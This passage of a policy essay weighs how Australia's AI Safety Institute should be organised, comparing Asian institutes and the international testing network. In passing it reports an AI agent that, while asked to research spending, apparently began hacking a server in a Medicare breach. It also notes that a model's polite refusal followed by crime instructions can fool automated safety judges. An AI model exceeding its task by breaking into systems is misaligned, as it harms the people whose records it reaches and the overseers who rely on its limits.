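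Ministers plan to introduce the legislation in 2027 and have not said how large the fines would be. If Parliament passes it, the law will test whether developers accept such rules or leave a market of fewer than 30 million people. PM&C also wants Australia to encourage frontier companies to do research and safety work there, which would give the government more leverage over them.

By then Australia had also created a central AI office. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, announced in July an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. Its first task was to put national AI standards into effect, starting largely with the electricity and water that large data centres use. The institute reports to the industry minister, so an urgent test result has to pass between departments to reach the Office of AI.

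### Four other designs

Other countries without a leading AI developer have organised their institutes differently. Japan and South Korea have companies that train large models, but those companies are not among the leading developers.

| Country | Where the institute sits | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | A secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency | No statute of its own, though a 2025 act created the AI headquarters above it |
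| South Korea | The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory | The AI Basic Act |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government designation |
| India | A hub in the government's IndiaAI Mission, with universities and other partners | Government programme |

Japan's institute is mainly a coordinating body. It opened in February 2024 to bring together the safety work of several ministries and write guidance on testing. In 2025 Japan's parliament passed an act that created an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and all cabinet ministers attend. Technical staff can therefore advise a cabinet-level body, while ministers make the political decisions. However, a secretariat that mostly coordinates other organisations may have few specialists able to check a developer's claims.

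South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 and gained a legal basis when the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The act also places safety duties on developers of the largest models, so the institute's technical work can support a law, which Australia's could not do in its first year. However, the act allows but does not require the science minister to run an AI safety research institute, so a future minister could shrink it without asking the legislature.

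In 2024, Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre, an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, its national AI safety institute. This saved the time needed to set up a new body, and a university can hire foreign researchers and publish their work more easily than a ministry can. But a university is less suited to handling secret intelligence or telling a minister in private that a favoured project is unsafe.

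India announced its institute in January 2025. A small hub sets priorities, and partner institutions do most of the research, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes. This suits a country with many languages and strong technical universities far from the capital. A university in Chennai can test a chatbot in Tamil while another in Kolkata tests it in Bengali. But the hub has to make their methods comparable, and its own staff may not know enough to respond if a dangerous model appears suddenly.

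### The international network

Ten governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. They agreed to cooperate in May, at a summit in Seoul, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Australia joined a year before it announced an institute, so a country does not need an institute to join.

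Members test models together partly to find out whether their tests work. In the first exercise in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on its general knowledge, its ability to stick to the facts in a given text, and its performance in several languages. The exercise showed that small differences in how each institute ran a test could change the score. For example, if two teams use the same questions but give the model different instructions, they may wrongly conclude that one version of the model is more accurate.

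Singapore led the next exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. They used another language model to evaluate the answers and had people check its evaluations.

The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the automatic judge's reliability varied too. If a model began a Telugu answer with a polite refusal and then explained how to commit a crime, the judge might mark the answer as safe because of the refusal, while a Telugu speaker would notice the rest. The participants concluded that testers need translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for the people who check the answers. The exercise covered only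 two models, too few to show how large the gap between languages generally is, but it gave smaller members a job that a large English-speaking institute could not easily do alone.

A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The participants focused on testing methods and did not try to rank the models. That was reasonable because an agent's score depends so much on the test conditions, but it meant the results gave ministers little direct guidance on which agents are safe.

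In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Australia's AI Safety Institute describes the network's aim as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation. The members also dropped "safety" from the name, as the American centre had done six months earlier, and this presumably made it easier for the United States to stay. The narrower purpose suits the joint tests well but is less useful to a member that wants the network to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release.

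A small member of the network gets methods it lacks the resources to develop alone, and contacts to call when something goes wrong. Membership does not entitle it to unreleased models or to another member's secret results. If Australia had relied on the network in June 2026, it would still have heard about the Medicare breach from OpenAI.

### What a national institute can do that others cannot

Local testing is the best reason for a country like Australia to have its own institute. More than a fifth of Australians speak a language other than English at home. Some Aboriginal people in northern Australia speak Kriol, and few testers in London or San Francisco could tell whether a health chatbot had misunderstood a question in Kriol. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also lists harms to First Nations people, such as stereotypes and falsified cultural works, that a foreign institute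 is unlikely to look for. Laws differ as well, so a chatbot could wrongly give a tenant in Brisbane advice based on English law.

Most of these tests need no special access, because the institute can run them on products that Australians already use. They are also cheap, since a few speakers of a language and a specialist in test design could learn a lot in a month.

Ministers also need advice from people who do not work for an AI developer. When OpenAI told Australia that its agent had not reached patient records, the government had to decide whether to believe it. Cybersecurity staff could examine the server, but they did not specialise in why an AI agent asked to research spending would start hacking, or whether similar agents might do it again. Institute staff with security clearances could ask the company both questions and brief ministers in confidence. Foreign institutes might help,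 but they would serve their own governments first.

The argument that an institute gives a country influence over international standards is weaker. Australia was a founding member of the network before it had an institute, and its researchers contributed to joint tests. Members will listen to a country because its specialists did useful work, and a university or science agency can employ those specialists too. An institute does give other countries a permanent team to work with, which matters for tests that last months.

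### Scarce experts and closed models

Opponents can point out that a new institute would take experts from other organizations that need them. If it hires five of the country's best AI safety researchers, a university could lose its research group, or an existing regulator could lose its only person who understands AI agents. The planned Australian regulator will soon compete for the same people.

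Getting access to models is a harder problem. Australia's agreements with developers are only memorandums of understanding, and Anthropic withheld a model even from the British institute, which has far more to offer in return. A developer three weeks from release has little reason to give that time to a fourth or fifth national tester. Australia can test open-weight models without permission, but these lag behind the best closed models, so the results come too late to warn a hospital about the newest one.

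Weak access to models leads to duplicated work. If the Australian institute tests a released model's general hacking ability, it will mostly repeat what Britain's larger team did months earlier. Independent repetition is somewhat useful, because the British institute makes mistakes and nobody inspects it. But Australia could repeat one important test a year as a check and spend the rest of its budget on questions nobody else is studying.

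Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* argues for giving the institute up to A$100 million a year, partly so that Australia can become a leader in the AI safety industry. That is 13 times its current funding, but a tiny share of the A$735 billion federal budget. The extra money would pay for better salaries and more computing power, but it would not oblige a Californian company to provide an unreleased model, so the planned law may do more for access than a larger budget.

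### Allies, universities or regulators

Australia could have an ally do the testing, for example by sending ten specialists to the British institute in return for its results. The specialists would have better equipment and access to more models than at home, and the two countries already share intelligence. But Britain would decide what to test, and its agreements with developers might not allow it to share everything. Australia would also have lost access when the White House interrupted Britain's in September 2026. Pooling with several allies would spread the cost but not remove the risk of losing access, because most of the models come from the United States.

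Universities could do much of the local testing and long-term research. Singapore and India rely on them, and Australia's commissioned study of agents is a small example of the same approach. Researchers can criticise the government openly and often keep their jobs when ministers lose interest. However, a three-year project grant does not give the government anyone to call in an emergency, such as an agent breaking into a public website. Some staff have to be public servants with access to classified information.

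Strengthening existing regulators would put the experts in bodies that have legal powers. The institute's budget could pay for five specialists at each of six regulators. Those at the medicines regulator could become very good at testing diagnostic software and help get a bad product withdrawn. But none of the teams would be large enough to study a frontier agent, and all six might end up testing the same underlying model.

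Australia would do best with a small central team that lends its specialists to regulators, checks other countries' tests and pays universities for most of the research. The team should give priority to local uses of AI and run only a few of its own tests on frontier models. It needs a legal right to be told of serious incidents at the same time as the affected agency, since the Medicare breach showed that specialists cannot help if they are not told.
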